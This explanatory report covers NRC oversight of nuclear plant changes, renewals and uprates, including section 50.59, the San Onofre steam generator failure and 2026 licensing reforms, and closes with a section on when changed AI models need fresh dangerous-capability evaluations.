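| Should the owner first try to change the equipment? | Yes, and show that this is impractical before asking for credit | No, staff judge only the safety of what the owner proposes |

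The staff's legal position was strong, and they added that emergency pumps can tolerate some cavitation. Their risk study was weaker support because it covered only one type of boiling-water reactor and left out earthquakes, fires and operator actions that could lower the pressure. Leaving out earthquakes is a serious omission because a single earthquake could both break a pipe and damage the containment. Owners sided with the staff. The owner of Monticello, for instance, treated the credit as an established part of its plant's licensing basis.

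The Commission backed the staff by four votes to one in March 2011. The NRC's voting record shows that Commissioner Apostolakis saw layered protection as essentially a reasonable balance between preventing core damage, keeping the containment intact and limiting the consequences, without requiring strict independence. Commissioner Magwood agreed but wanted the staff to study the risks they had left out. Chairman Jaczko dissented and supported the ACRS. All five had voted before the Fukushima accident began on 11 March.

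The ACRS won a requirement that owners who ask for new or increased credit account for uncertainty and margin in their pump calculations, although plants with existing approvals don't have to redo theirs. In a 2014 letter about a new reactor design, the committee told the agency that the staff's position still did not resolve its concerns.

Monticello received its uprate in December 2013 with the pressure credit. Browns Ferry, an Alabama plant with three boiling-water reactors, took longer. Its owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, first applied for a large uprate in 2004 and submitted a new application in 2015 that included GE-Hitachi's analysis of the loads on the steam dryers. The NRC approved increases of 14.3 percent for all three reactors in August 2017. The new application appears to have shown that the pumps would work without credit for containment pressure. If so, it supports the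 ACRS's view that owners should look for an alternative before they ask to make one barrier depend on another.

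## Which plant changes need a new approval

Renewals and uprates always need the NRC's approval because they change the license. Owners make many more changes that don't change the license, such as replacing a valve or rewriting a procedure. Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations lets them make such a change without approval unless it meets one of eight criteria. The owner of the San Onofre plant in California replaced its steam generators largely under this rule, and the new ones failed so badly that the plant closed.

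### The eight criteria

The owner compares the proposed change with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents it must withstand. According to eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the owner must first obtain a license amendment if the change would do any of the following:

1. make an accident covered in the report more frequent, by more than a minimal amount
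2. make important equipment more likely to malfunction, by more than a minimal amount
3. make the consequences of an accident more than minimally worse
4. make the consequences of a malfunction more than minimally worse
5. create the possibility of a new type of accident
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a new kind of result
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds back fission products
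8. depart from the method of evaluation described in the report

A change that requires new technical specifications also needs an amendment, however harmless it is.

The NRC (1999) revised the rule to allow minimal increases without approval. Under the older wording, owners could need approval for any increase. The agency treats an increase in radiation dose as minimal if it is no more than 10 percent of the difference between the calculated dose and the limit, and the resulting dose stays within a guideline value that NRC reviewers apply. For example, if control room operators would receive 3 rem in an accident and the limit is 5 rem, the owner may add up to 0.2 rem without approval. Engineers usually judge increases in frequency and likelihood without a calculation.

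The seventh criterion protects limits such as the highest pressure the coolant system may reach, but not the margin between the calculated pressure and that limit. Before 1999 the rule required approval for reducing a "margin of safety", but owners and NRC staff disagreed about what the phrase meant. An owner may now use up most of a calculated margin without approval, as long as the result stays within the limit and the change meets no other criterion.

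The eighth criterion makes that freedom less risky. An owner may adjust part of a method only if the new results are "conservative or essentially the same", where conservative means closer to the limit. The owner may switch to a different method only if the NRC has approved it for the intended application. Without this criterion, an owner could gain margin by choosing a more favorable calculation and then use up that margin without an NRC review.

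### A change that passes and one that does not

Suppose an owner wants to replace a feedwater valve with a model that closes faster. If the valve closed by mistake, the steam generators would lose their water supply sooner, and reactor coolant pressure would peak higher. The safety analysis report lists a peak of 2,670 pounds per square inch, and the limit is 2,750. Using the same method, the owner's engineers calculate a new peak of 2,680. The new valve is as reliable as the old one, its failure leads to the same accident, and no additional radioactive material escapes. The technical specifications don't mention the valve. The owner may install it without new approval, but must keep a written evaluation and include a summary in the next report to the NRC, due at least every 24 months.

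A second valve closes even faster, and the calculated peak is 2,760. This exceeds the limit, so the owner needs an amendment. Raising the limit to 2,800 would also require one. If the owner instead uses a newer computer model, the calculated peak for the same valve is 2,700, which is within the limit. But this changes the method, so the owner still needs an amendment unless the NRC has approved the model for this use.

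Even with an approved model, the owner can't subtract the old figure of 2,670 from 2,700 and conclude that pressure rises by 30. The new model might give 2,640 for the original valve, which would make the true increase 60. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, NRC staff pointed out in 1997 that a valid comparison uses the same method for both the old and new conditions.

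### The San Onofre steam generators

San Onofre 2 and 3, two pressurized-water reactors, began commercial operation in 1983 and 1984. By the early 2000s their steam generators were wearing out. The owner, Southern California Edison, ordered four new ones from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, in a project expected to cost about $680 million. The new generators were as tall and wide as the originals, but each had a different tube alloy, a new design for the bars that keep the tubes from vibrating, and 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350.

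In 2006 Edison told the NRC that it would replace the steam generators under section 50.59. It sought amendments only for related technical specifications, such as the criteria for inspecting and repairing tubes. In its review, Edison found three issues that needed a full evaluation, all changes in calculation methods, and concluded that none required approval.

On 31 January 2012, a tube leaked in one of Unit 3's new steam generators, less than a year after workers finished installing them. Operators shut the reactor down. The estimated dose to a member of the public was 0.00005 millirem, one two-millionth of the annual limit. But more than 100 tubes had worn against their neighbors, and eight later failed pressure tests, which meant they could have broken in some accidents. A broken tube lets radioactive coolant into the steam system, which can release it outside the containment. Unit 2,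 whose steam generators had the same design, had two tubes with this kind of wear.

The cause was fluid-elastic instability. When fluid flows across a bundle of tubes fast enough, a small movement of one tube changes the flow in a way that pushes the tube further. Above a critical speed, the flow adds energy faster than friction and the surrounding fluid can remove it, and the vibration grows until something stops it. Engineers estimate that speed with a formula:

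$$v_{\text{crit}} = K f d \sqrt{\frac{m\,\delta}{\rho\, d^2}}$$

Here *f* is the tube's natural frequency, *d* its diameter, *m* its mass per unit length, *δ* the damping and *ρ* the density of the fluid. *K* is determined by experiment. The natural frequency is inversely proportional to the square of the length between supports. If a support stops holding the tube and the free length doubles, the critical speed drops to a quarter of its previous value. The same flow that was at half the critical speed is then at twice the critical speed.

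Each tube bends into a U at the top, where flat bars separate it from the tubes on either side. The bars block sideways movement, but only friction keeps the U from moving within its own plane. Designers had assumed that preventing sideways instability would also prevent in-plane instability, which no steam generator was known to have experienced. *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015) reports that the bars at San Onofre pressed too lightly on the tubes to stop them sliding. Mitsubishi's computer models had also miscalculated the flow around the tubes, so the steam generators were much closer to instability than the models predicted.

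Edison proposed running Unit 2 at up to 70 percent power for 150 days before inspecting the tubes again. In May 2013 an NRC licensing board ruled that the agency's process for deciding on a restart amounted to a license amendment, which would have entitled opponents to a hearing. Edison announced on 7 June that both reactors would close permanently. The Commission later vacated the board's ruling because the closure had made it moot.

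### Whether prior approval was required

Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, petitioned the NRC in June 2012 to make Edison apply for an amendment. Members of Congress also asked how an owner could replace such large components without one. But component size is not one of the eight criteria. Of the 65 plants with steam generators, 53 had replaced them under section 50.59 since 1989, and six had obtained an amendment first.

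The NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency independently, interviewed 30 NRC employees and four current or former Edison employees. The inspector general's report, *NRC Inspector General Report on San Onofre failure and CFR50.59* (2014), lists at least 14 changes in methods of evaluation missing from Edison's screening document. A regional inspection team had reviewed the document in 2009, as one of 35 items, and found no problem. The inspector who did most of that review spent two or three days on it, during roughly his second inspection of this kind. The investigators concluded there was "no assurance" that the team had been right to accept the replacement without an amendment.

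Even after the plant had closed, senior officials disagreed about whether Edison had needed an amendment. The leader of the NRC team that investigated the leak thought it had not, but acknowledged that the team had checked only a sample and could have missed something. The acting head of reactor regulation said the gaps in the documents made it impossible to tell. The region's former deputy administrator believed Edison should have applied for one. He also called the design fundamentally flawed and said the NRC would not have approved it.

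One disputed change was Edison's replacement of ANSYS, a program for calculating stress, with another called ABAQUS. Edison said the two gave results within 1 percent of each other and treated the replacement as a change to part of a method. NRC inspectors decided that it was a switch to a different method, which required prior approval for the intended application. But they recorded only a minor violation, because the agency had accepted ABAQUS for "similar applications" at other plants. The NRC Office of the Inspector General pointed out that the regulation uses the word "intended", not "similar".

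The evidence doesn't settle whether Edison needed an amendment, but it shows that the NRC could not work out the answer from Edison's records. This is a serious failing because the rule depends on owners documenting their own decisions.

### Whether a review would have caught the fault

Dapas and colleagues argue that section 50.59 had no bearing on the flaw. Under NRC rules, the owner must first verify that a design is sound and then consider whether it needs approval. Edison failed at the first step, and the NRC cited it for inadequate design control. Nobody had recognized the flaw, so it could not have influenced the answers to the eight questions.

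The rule works best for changes that the plant owner already understands, because the owner uses its own analysis to decide whether a change needs outside review. If that analysis is wrong, the owner may not see that the change could cause a new kind of malfunction, in which case the reviewers who might have found the error never see the design.

A review might still have missed the problem, because the available design tools did not fully cover in-plane instability even in 2015, and the NRC's own review guidance was vague about tube vibration. But reviewers could have questioned Mitsubishi's flow model without predicting the exact mechanism. The flow conditions in the new steam generators appear to have been outside the range of successful experience at other plants, and a comparison could have prompted those questions. NRC staff later decided to write guidance for making this comparison,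 with a detailed review for designs outside the proven range. Prior approval would therefore have given a real, though probably not high, chance of catching the fault.

The staff rejected any change to the rule. They also saw nothing wrong with an owner designing a replacement to avoid needing approval, since a design that meets none of the eight criteria stays close to what the NRC has already accepted. That reasoning holds for an ordinary valve but is less convincing for a component with thousands of new tubes, whose important differences from the original may not appear in the safety analysis report.

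### How small changes add up

An average reactor has about 475 screenings a year to decide whether a change needs the eight-part evaluation, and about five changes a year get that evaluation. Nationally, screenings and evaluations total about 49,000 a year. Over a 20-year renewal term, one reactor would have about 9,500 screenings and 100 evaluations.

NRC inspectors check a sample every three years. Under the procedure in force in 2009, they reviewed 6 to 12 evaluations and 12 to 25 changes that the owner had screened out. At average rates, a plant with two reactors would complete about 30 evaluations and 2,850 screenings in three years, so the inspectors would see 20 to 40 percent of the evaluations but less than 1 percent of the screenings. An NRC review covering 12 years of these inspections found 138 violations or other shortcomings, all of low safety significance. This is reassuring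 about the typical change, but such a small sample could easily miss a rare, serious mistake.

Each new evaluation starts from the plant as earlier changes have left it. This works well for a calculated pressure with a fixed limit, because the calculation includes the earlier changes and would show if the total passed the limit. It works less well for the minimal-increase criteria. In the control-room example, the owner could add 0.2 rem the first time, 0.18 the next, and a little less each time after that. Seven such changes would raise the dose from 3 rem to about 4 and use up more than half the original margin, although a single change of that size would be about five times the permitted increase.

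In 1999 the ACRS told the NRC that the 10 percent figure "lacks sufficient justification" and asked the staff to say more about managing incremental changes. Engineers can compare the result of a new dose calculation with the original, but they may not record any number when they judge that a pump has become only slightly less reliable. The eight criteria don't require anyone to add up a series of such judgments.

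The main record of accumulated changes is the safety analysis report, which owners must update regularly. Owners also send the NRC summaries of their section 50.59 changes. Project managers at headquarters are supposed to review each update within 90 days and take the summaries into account. The NRC Office of the Inspector General examined the 21 most recent updates handled by two branches:

| Time until review | Updates |
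|---|---|
| Within 90 days | 5 |
| Between 90 days and a year | 7 |
| More than a year | 9 |

Only two of the reviews mentioned the summaries. Two project managers said the task had low priority, and a former head of reactor regulation called it a bookkeeping exercise. At San Onofre, the NRC had documented two reviews in ten years, although Edison had submitted six updates. Regional staff later found that the report omitted many changes made to the steam generators over 25 years. Small changes can therefore add up unnoticed, both because the criteria apply to each change separately and because the NRC has not always read the document that compiles them. In 2015 the staff promised clearer instructions and training for these reviews.

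### Risk thresholds in Regulatory Guide 1.174

A plant's probabilistic risk assessment is another way to judge a change. It models many accident sequences and combines them into two totals. Core damage frequency is the expected number of accidents per year that damage the core. Large early release frequency is the expected number per year that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate.

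The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 sets out how much a change may raise these totals when an owner uses risk results to support a license amendment:

| Increase in core damage frequency per year | Increase in large early release frequency per year | The NRC's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 10,000,000 | Considers the change, usually without a detailed calculation of the plant's total risk |
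| Up to 1 in 100,000 | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it if total core damage frequency is below 1 in 10,000 and total release frequency below 1 in 100,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in 1,000,000 | Does not normally consider it |

Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 30 in a million per year, and a change would add 0.5 in a million, which is in the lowest band. Twenty such changes would raise the total to 40 in a million, an increase of a third. The guide therefore tells owners and NRC staff to consider the cumulative effect of earlier changes. Even when the added risk is low, it also requires that the plant keep adequate safety margins and several independent layers of protection.

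### The 2026 proposals

In July 2026 the NRC proposed two changes to section 50.59 as part of its broad revision of licensing rules. The first would let owners use core damage and large early release frequencies to show that a plant change raises the likelihood of accidents or malfunctions no more than minimally. This would affect only the first two criteria. Owners would need a risk model that fully covers the change and that the NRC has already accepted in an earlier application. They could also keep using engineering judgment.

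The NRC argues that risk models have matured since 1999, when it declined to allow them for this purpose, and that using numbers would make decisions more consistent. It already uses such models in several other areas. An up-to-date risk model also adds small changes together, which the current process does badly. To get that benefit, owners would have to report the running total as well as each increase.

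The proposal would also change what the first two criteria measure. Suppose a new relay is twice as likely to fail as the old one, but its failure hardly ever leads to core damage. The owner might need approval under the present test but not under the new one. If the risk model is accurate about the relay, this would free reviewers for more important work. But a failure missing from the model adds nothing to the calculated risk. A risk assessment of San Onofre's new steam generators would probably have used the ordinary frequency of tube ruptures, because nobody expected the new kind of wear.

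The second proposal would let owners change their methods of evaluation under an NRC-approved program, without getting approval for each new method. The program would cover verification, which checks that software solves its equations correctly; validation, which compares its results with experiments; and uncertainty quantification, which estimates how far the results could be wrong. The NRC would approve a program for each method in question rather than set one procedure for all of them.

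The agency says the present rule discourages owners from adopting better models because each one may need an amendment. It cites guidance from the Food and Drug Administration as evidence that other regulators are moving toward judging how an organization tests its models. Developers of new reactors would benefit most, since they start with little operating data and could improve their methods as they collect more.

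The Commission gave the main argument against this proposal in 1999. It wrote the eighth criterion to allow "only a small degree of flexibility" when a new method gives less conservative results, because the NRC had relied on the old conservatisms when it licensed the plant. Under the proposal, an owner could replace those conservatisms and use the freed margin without an NRC review of the new calculation. A strict program might still prevent errors like Mitsubishi's by requiring a comparison with measured flows in similar steam generators. That would depend on who chose the experiments and whether the experiments covered the conditions in the new design, and the owner would do most of the choosing and checking.

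The proposed rule appeared in the Federal Register on 16 July, and the comment period ended on 31 August, according to the American Nuclear Society. Owners of existing plants had to keep using the 1999 version of the eight criteria while the NRC considered a final rule. The agency has already gone further for some new designs. In a guide effective from 11 June 2026, it accepts an industry method as an alternative to the eight criteria, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*. The Nuclear Energy Institute wrote that method for advanced reactors whose safety case is built on a risk assessment from the start.

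## Who checks the case for a renewal or uprate, and how quickly

An owner can make many changes to a plant on its own judgment, but it has to convince others before a renewal or an uprate. NRC staff review the application, the ACRS has advised on renewals and large uprates, and opponents can ask for a hearing and then go to court. All of them start from the owner's account of the plant. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide renewals within a year. The agency has since shortened most of these checks and moved to drop one.

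### What NRC staff check

A renewal application goes through much the same staff review as a large uprate. Specialists audit the plant documents that support the application and send the owner written questions. The owner answers under oath and often changes the application as a result. Much of the staff's work is checking the owner's inputs, methods and reasoning.

In September 2007 the NRC's inspector general published an audit of the agency's license renewal reviews. The auditors interviewed staff, examined a sample of reviewers' reports, and judged the renewal process comprehensive overall. But the reports often didn't show what the reviewers had done to verify an owner's claims or why they had found a program adequate, and some passages repeated the application almost word for word. Some reviewers searched a plant's operating records themselves, while others relied on what the owner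 had selected.

NRC managers accepted most of the audit's recommendations and tightened the guidance on writing reports and reviewing operating experience. Opponents of four pending renewals, including Indian Point and Vermont Yankee, asked the Commission to suspend them because of the audit. The Commission refused in 2008 because it read the findings as criticism of the documentation, not the reviews. The audit didn't prove that reviewers had skipped their checks, but a reader of their reports couldn't tell a careful review from a superficial one, which is a serious defect in a public safety decision.

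The NRC appears never to have refused a renewal after a full review. A strict reviewer could have the same record, because some applications never reach a decision and owners who stay in the process can usually win approval by agreeing to the inspections the staff want. In 2005 the staff sent back the first application for Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania as incomplete, and the owner submitted a new one two years later. The owner of Crystal River in Florida withdrew its application after deciding to close the plant. Better measures of the reviews would be how much applications change under questioning and how often plants later find damage that the review should have anticipated. Indian Point's bolts are a mixed example, because the renewal program found the damage but had scheduled the first test too late.

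### Three levels of review

The staff no longer examine every part of a renewal application equally closely. NRC's *Appendix C* describes a "tiered approach" with three levels of review:

| Level | What staff read | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The application, operating experience, the documents behind each program, engineering analyses, procedures, test results and corrective actions | A program unique to the plant, or recent unexpected degradation |
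| Modified | The application, operating experience and the documents behind each program, with others at the reviewer's discretion | A program that has to go well beyond an industry standard |
| Confirmation | The application and operating experience, with a sample of details from the documents behind the program | A mature program that matches the NRC's catalog and has passed an earlier review |

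A panel assigns each type of program or calculation to a level for all plants, and reviewers adjust the level for a particular plant. This is a sensible use of limited time, because reviewers learn little from rereading the same standard program, and a plant with an unusual history deserves more of their attention.

The method is weaker where it relies on risk models. The NRC acknowledges that these models have not traditionally predicted how aging causes pipes, vessels and other passive parts to fail. When a model ranks a valve as important, it is usually because the valve must open or close, but a renewal review examines whether the valve's body will hold pressure. In 1991 the agency refused to let owners exclude parts from the review on the basis of risk models alone. The tiered approach doesn't exclude any parts, but it uses risk rankings to help decide how closely reviewers look.

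A clean record also counts toward a lighter review, which can mislead, as the NRC found with the buried iron pipes at Surry.

The staff have also changed how they review operating experience, one of the subjects of the 2007 audit. For initial renewals, they typically searched the plant's records themselves, including inspection results and reports of equipment problems. For renewals to 80 years, they mainly check the method the owner used to choose relevant events, though they can still ask for an independent search. This saves time, but checking that the method is sound won't reveal an event that the owner misclassified. At Davis-Besse, for example, the owner had many records of boric acid and rust but misjudged what they meant.

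### The advisory committee

In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan. The ACRS reported internally that it lacked the information to say whether the plant could run safely, but the Atomic Energy Commission issued a conditional permit anyway. Congress responded in 1957 by writing the committee into law and making its reports public, according to *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*, a Columbia University study by Bowen, Ponangi and former NRC chairman Meserve (2026).

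The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards questions the NRC staff and the applicant in public meetings and sends the Commission a letter. The staff must answer any recommendations, and the Commission settles disagreements. The committee can't veto an application. "We are not a gate that you have to go through," its chairman, Greg Halnon, told the commissioners in June 2026, according to the transcript of NRC's *Meeting with Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2026).

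The staff mostly check whether a plant complies with each requirement, while the committee looks at whether the whole safety case holds together. In 1959 the committee would not endorse an unusual reactor at Piqua, Ohio, without a more substantial containment, and the applicant agreed to build one. In 1964 its concern that a control rod could shoot out of the core at Connecticut Yankee led to design changes in large reactors. At the June meeting, the committee's vice chairman, Dave Petti, said that he can't tell from a dose below the limit how close the plant comes to its temperature limits. He was talking about new designs, but the same applies to an uprated reactor.

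Section 54.25, reproduced in eCFR's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, requires the NRC to refer every renewal application to that committee. On 17 November 2026 the NRC published a rule removing this requirement, 91 FR 73647, as a direct final rule, which agencies use when they expect no serious opposition. It takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

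The rule also drops language on referring license amendments, which include uprates, to the committee. It ends the committee's three-yearly reviews of NRC safety research, along with its right to propose a new regulation and get an answer within 90 days. The Commission may still ask for advice on a particular case. The committee must have at least seven members. It has recently had nine, and the law allows up to 15.

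The NRC has a strong legal basis for the rule. The Atomic Energy Act doesn't require the committee to review renewals, and since 1962 it has required a review of amendments only when the Commission asks for one. The executive order required the agency to cut the committee's work to the legal minimum. Halnon endorsed the rule in a statement carried by Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), but he mentioned only advanced technologies, not old plants.

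Bowen and colleagues also thought the NRC could revisit the renewal requirement now that it has more experience. But for new reactors, they proposed letting the committee decide which reviews to decline. The new rule leaves that choice to the Commission, which receives the committee's advice.

The change will save little time. The committee's past reviews took about 3 to 11 percent of the time needed to license a new reactor, according to Bowen and colleagues. For each renewal application, the NRC expects to save 87.5 hours of review and $23,000 in travel, according to the investment newsletter *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026). For the 85 renewals it expects, that comes to about 7,400 hours, compared with 73,100 hours from ending the research reviews.

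The committee has usually agreed with the staff on renewals, so approving them without its routine review may also reduce safety only slightly. Large uprates are a bigger concern, because a future application that raises questions like those the committee pressed at Vermont Yankee will reach it only if the Commission chooses to send it.

### Hearings and courts

A hearing takes place only if someone asks for it, shows a stake in the outcome and raises a specific objection within the scope of the review. A licensing board, usually made up of a lawyer and two technical experts, then decides the dispute.

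Opponents rarely stop a renewal this way, but they can improve it. At Oyster Creek in New Jersey, citizens' groups objected that the owner had no plan to keep measuring a corroded part of the steel containment shell. The owner then promised new measurements that weren't in its original application, and the board dismissed the objection as moot. The groups next argued that the measurements would be too infrequent, but lost after a hearing in 2007. At Seabrook, C-10 won its extra license conditions more than three years after it first petitioned.

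The NRC published a rule on 3 November 2026 that sets shorter schedules for cases announced from 3 December. It puts renewals and most license amendments on a "focused" track, where the agency expects cases to take about 11 to 13.5 months, according to the National Law Review (2026). Measurement and stretch uprates go on an "expedited" track of less than six months. Seabrook's dispute took about three times as long as the focused track would have allowed.

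The rule keeps the basic tests for getting a hearing, but opponents must now name the legal requirement behind each objection. The NRC dropped a proposal to restrict representation by non-lawyers, which would have hurt small local groups. It also dropped a plan to make opponents argue the merits before a board had accepted their objection. But NRC staff no longer have to compile a file of documents for the hearing. After a set date, anyone with a new objection must meet the stricter test for reopening a closed record, which could shut out objections to problems that emerge late in the staff's review.

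Opponents who lose at the NRC can go to a federal appeals court, but judges seldom overrule the agency on engineering. In 1983 the Supreme Court told judges to defer most when an agency makes scientific predictions within its expertise. A federal court upheld Oyster Creek's license renewal in 2011.

Environmental challenges have had more effect, though the largest success came when the Commission reversed its own 2020 ruling. Its February 2022 decision interrupted subsequent renewals and followed challenges from the Natural Resources Defense Council, Friends of the Earth, Beyond Nuclear and Miami Waterkeeper. The general environmental statement treated 59 of 78 issues as the same at every site but did not cover years 60 to 80 of operation, so the gap affected every application that relied on it. According to POWER's *NRC Dramatically Reconsiders SLR Approvals, Sets New Conditions for Nuclear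 Life Extensions*, the decision created hurdles for at least 20 reactors. The NRC also returned the expiry dates at Turkey Point and Peach Bottom to year 60 until it completed new environmental reviews.

In July 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the NRC's generic environmental analysis of severe accidents for license renewals (Patel, 2026, *Federal Court Upholds NRC’s Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals*). Owners can therefore keep using it in environmental reviews instead of arguing the issue again at each plant.

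### Reviews in under 12 months

In the year after the executive order, the NRC renewed the licenses of 18 reactors with a combined output of nearly 17,000 megawatts. It reviewed the application for Robinson, in South Carolina, in less than 12 months and called this its fastest renewal ever (NRC, 2026). The review for Hatch also took less than a year. In 2006, Chockie and Gregor reported that a renewal without a hearing took 22 months. Renewal took about 23 months for Turkey Point, the first plant to get permission to run for 80 years, and 29 months for Diablo Canyon.

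The NRC has targets for uprates as well:

| Application | Target for the NRC's decision | Expected length of any hearing |
|---|---|---|
| License renewal | 12 months | 11 to 13.5 months |
| Extended uprate | 12 months | 11 to 13.5 months, as an ordinary license amendment |
| Stretch uprate | 9 months | Under 6 months |
| Measurement uprate | 6 months | Under 6 months |

The uprate targets are largely untested, since the latest approval on the NRC's list dates from 2021. Extended uprates will be the hardest to review on time. Vermont Yankee's review took two and a half years, and the review of Browns Ferry's second application took nearly two. Much of that time went into technical questions about steam dryers and emergency pumps that a deadline wouldn't have resolved.

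A shorter review can involve as much work as a longer one, because some of the old delay was time spent waiting for documents or answers. Cutting that wait doesn't reduce safety. According to Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026), Michele Sampson, an NRC licensing official, said the one-year schedule depends on "a high-quality application" and good communication, and that complications could slow a review. The length of a review is therefore a poor measure of its quality unless the NRC also reports how many hours its staff spent, what they questioned and what the owner changed.

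### Experience and independence

Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, argues that faster decisions are compatible with safety. The agency has completed 125 renewals, and plants have operated beyond year 40 since 2009, so it knows which questions tend to matter. This is a persuasive case for a shorter review of a plant with ordinary equipment and a good record.

The case depends on keeping staff with that experience. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the NRC had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks" and would replace them with interns and fellows. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, the White House budget proposal for 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time positions. A tiered review needs experienced staff more than a uniform one does, because reviewers have to judge which checks they can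 safely skip.

Even a well-staffed agency can come under political pressure. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner and former chairman. Bowen and colleagues write that the administration has "broadly challenged the independence of the NRC", and they see an independent ACRS as one protection against political influence. The Union of Concerned Scientists opposed another of the new rules, which lets applicants reuse safety data from Energy Department and military reactor projects. Opponents said the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently.

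Small declines in how many errors each stage of review catches can add up. Suppose the staff catch 80 percent of the serious errors in applications, and the ACRS catches a quarter of those that remain. Of 100 errors, 20 get past the staff and 15 get past both. If the staff catch only 70 percent and the committee no longer reviews applications, 30 get through, twice as many as before. Nobody has measured the real rates, so neither the NRC's confidence nor its critics' alarm is based on them. For routine renewals, the committee may catch almost none of the errors the staff miss.

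The inspector general could help settle whether faster reviews miss anything by repeating the 2007 audit on the Robinson and Hatch reviews. A second team could also redo part of each review without seeing the first team's conclusions, then compare the findings. This would cost far less than returning to 22-month reviews.

### A 40-year renewal

Executive Order 14300 also directed the NRC to reconsider how long a renewed license lasts and to extend the period "as appropriate based on available technological and safety data". The agency responded by proposing a 40-year term. Sampson pointed out that 40 years is the agency's traditional license term. The NRC attributes the wider package of changes to decades of operating experience, and according to the agency, Nieh said the package removes "unnecessary conservatism". The proposal would also let owners suggest their own risk-based criteria for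 renewal, include less in their applications and keep fewer records afterward.

Nuclear News reported in August that the final rule was expected in December. Nieh had earlier told reporters that the Commission would review it around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

The NRC originally set the 20-year limit because knowledge of aging was incomplete. In 1991 it said that a limit would give "a useful opportunity to validate and reassess" what engineers understood. The NRC quotes this reasoning in its description of tiered reviews, next to a graph in which failures become rarer after a plant's early years, level off and then rise as parts wear out. It warns that maintenance that worked in the past may not be suitable in the future.

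Operating experience gives only limited support for a longer renewal term. The oldest US reactors still running, Nine Mile Point 1 and Ginna in New York, are about 57 years old, and no commercial reactor has yet run for 60 years. A 40-year renewal from year 60 would therefore rely on projections for a period that nobody has observed. Review time per year of permitted operation would also fall, from about 1.1 months for a 22-month review of a 20-year renewal to 0.3 months for a 12-month review of a 40-year renewal.

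Supporters can use the NRC's argument for a narrow review, that continuous oversight deals with safety problems without waiting for a renewal. This is a good argument for known problems, but preparing an application can reveal others, as it did at Seabrook. Opponents can also seek a hearing at renewal on how the whole plant is aging. A 40-year license with a required reassessment after 20 years would keep both opportunities, and most of the savings if the owner had to submit only new evidence and revised projections.

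## When a changed AI model must be assessed again

AI developers also have to decide when an earlier safety assessment no longer covers a product, and they do so far more often than reactor owners. Their main assessment is the dangerous-capability evaluation. Before releasing a model, the developer tests how much it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and how much AI research it could do without people. If any of these abilities reaches a threshold set in the company's safety policy, the company has to add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or tighter security against theft of the model. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High threshold for models that could amplify existing paths to severe harm and a Critical threshold for models that could open up new ones.

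An assessment result applies to a model tested in a particular way on a particular date. Afterward, the developer can train the model further. Without changing the model itself, it can also add new tools, such as a web browser, or improve the harness, which is the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions. It can let the model work longer on each task, or offer it to more people, which adds no capability but creates more chances for misuse. Customers can make some of these changes themselves, and anyone who can download a model can make nearly all of them.

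### How much a change can add

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) gave early estimates of the gains from such changes in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed published results and converted each improvement into the extra computing power that training would have needed to produce the same gain. Most of the techniques matched the gain from a more than fivefold increase in computing power, and some matched a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training, usually cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. The models in that review are long obsolete, but newer measurements also show large gains.

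On a single day in September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs AI benchmarks, published scores for OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses. The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with the other.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
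|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. The two harnesses' best scores come from different effort settings, and at maximum effort their scores differ by 35.9 points. The better harness also cost less to run.

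The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. ARC Prize had tested Sol with the Standard harness, and Astra scored 62.7 percent with that harness. Roughly 55 points of the difference therefore came from the new model and 37 from the new harness.

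This is weak evidence about dangerous capabilities, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals and require no knowledge of biology or hacking. OpenAI uses the Adapter's memory features in its own products, so the lower score mostly reflects a handicap in the test. Such a handicap could be serious in safety testing, because testers who use a poor harness may place a model below a threshold that it exceeds when customers use it.

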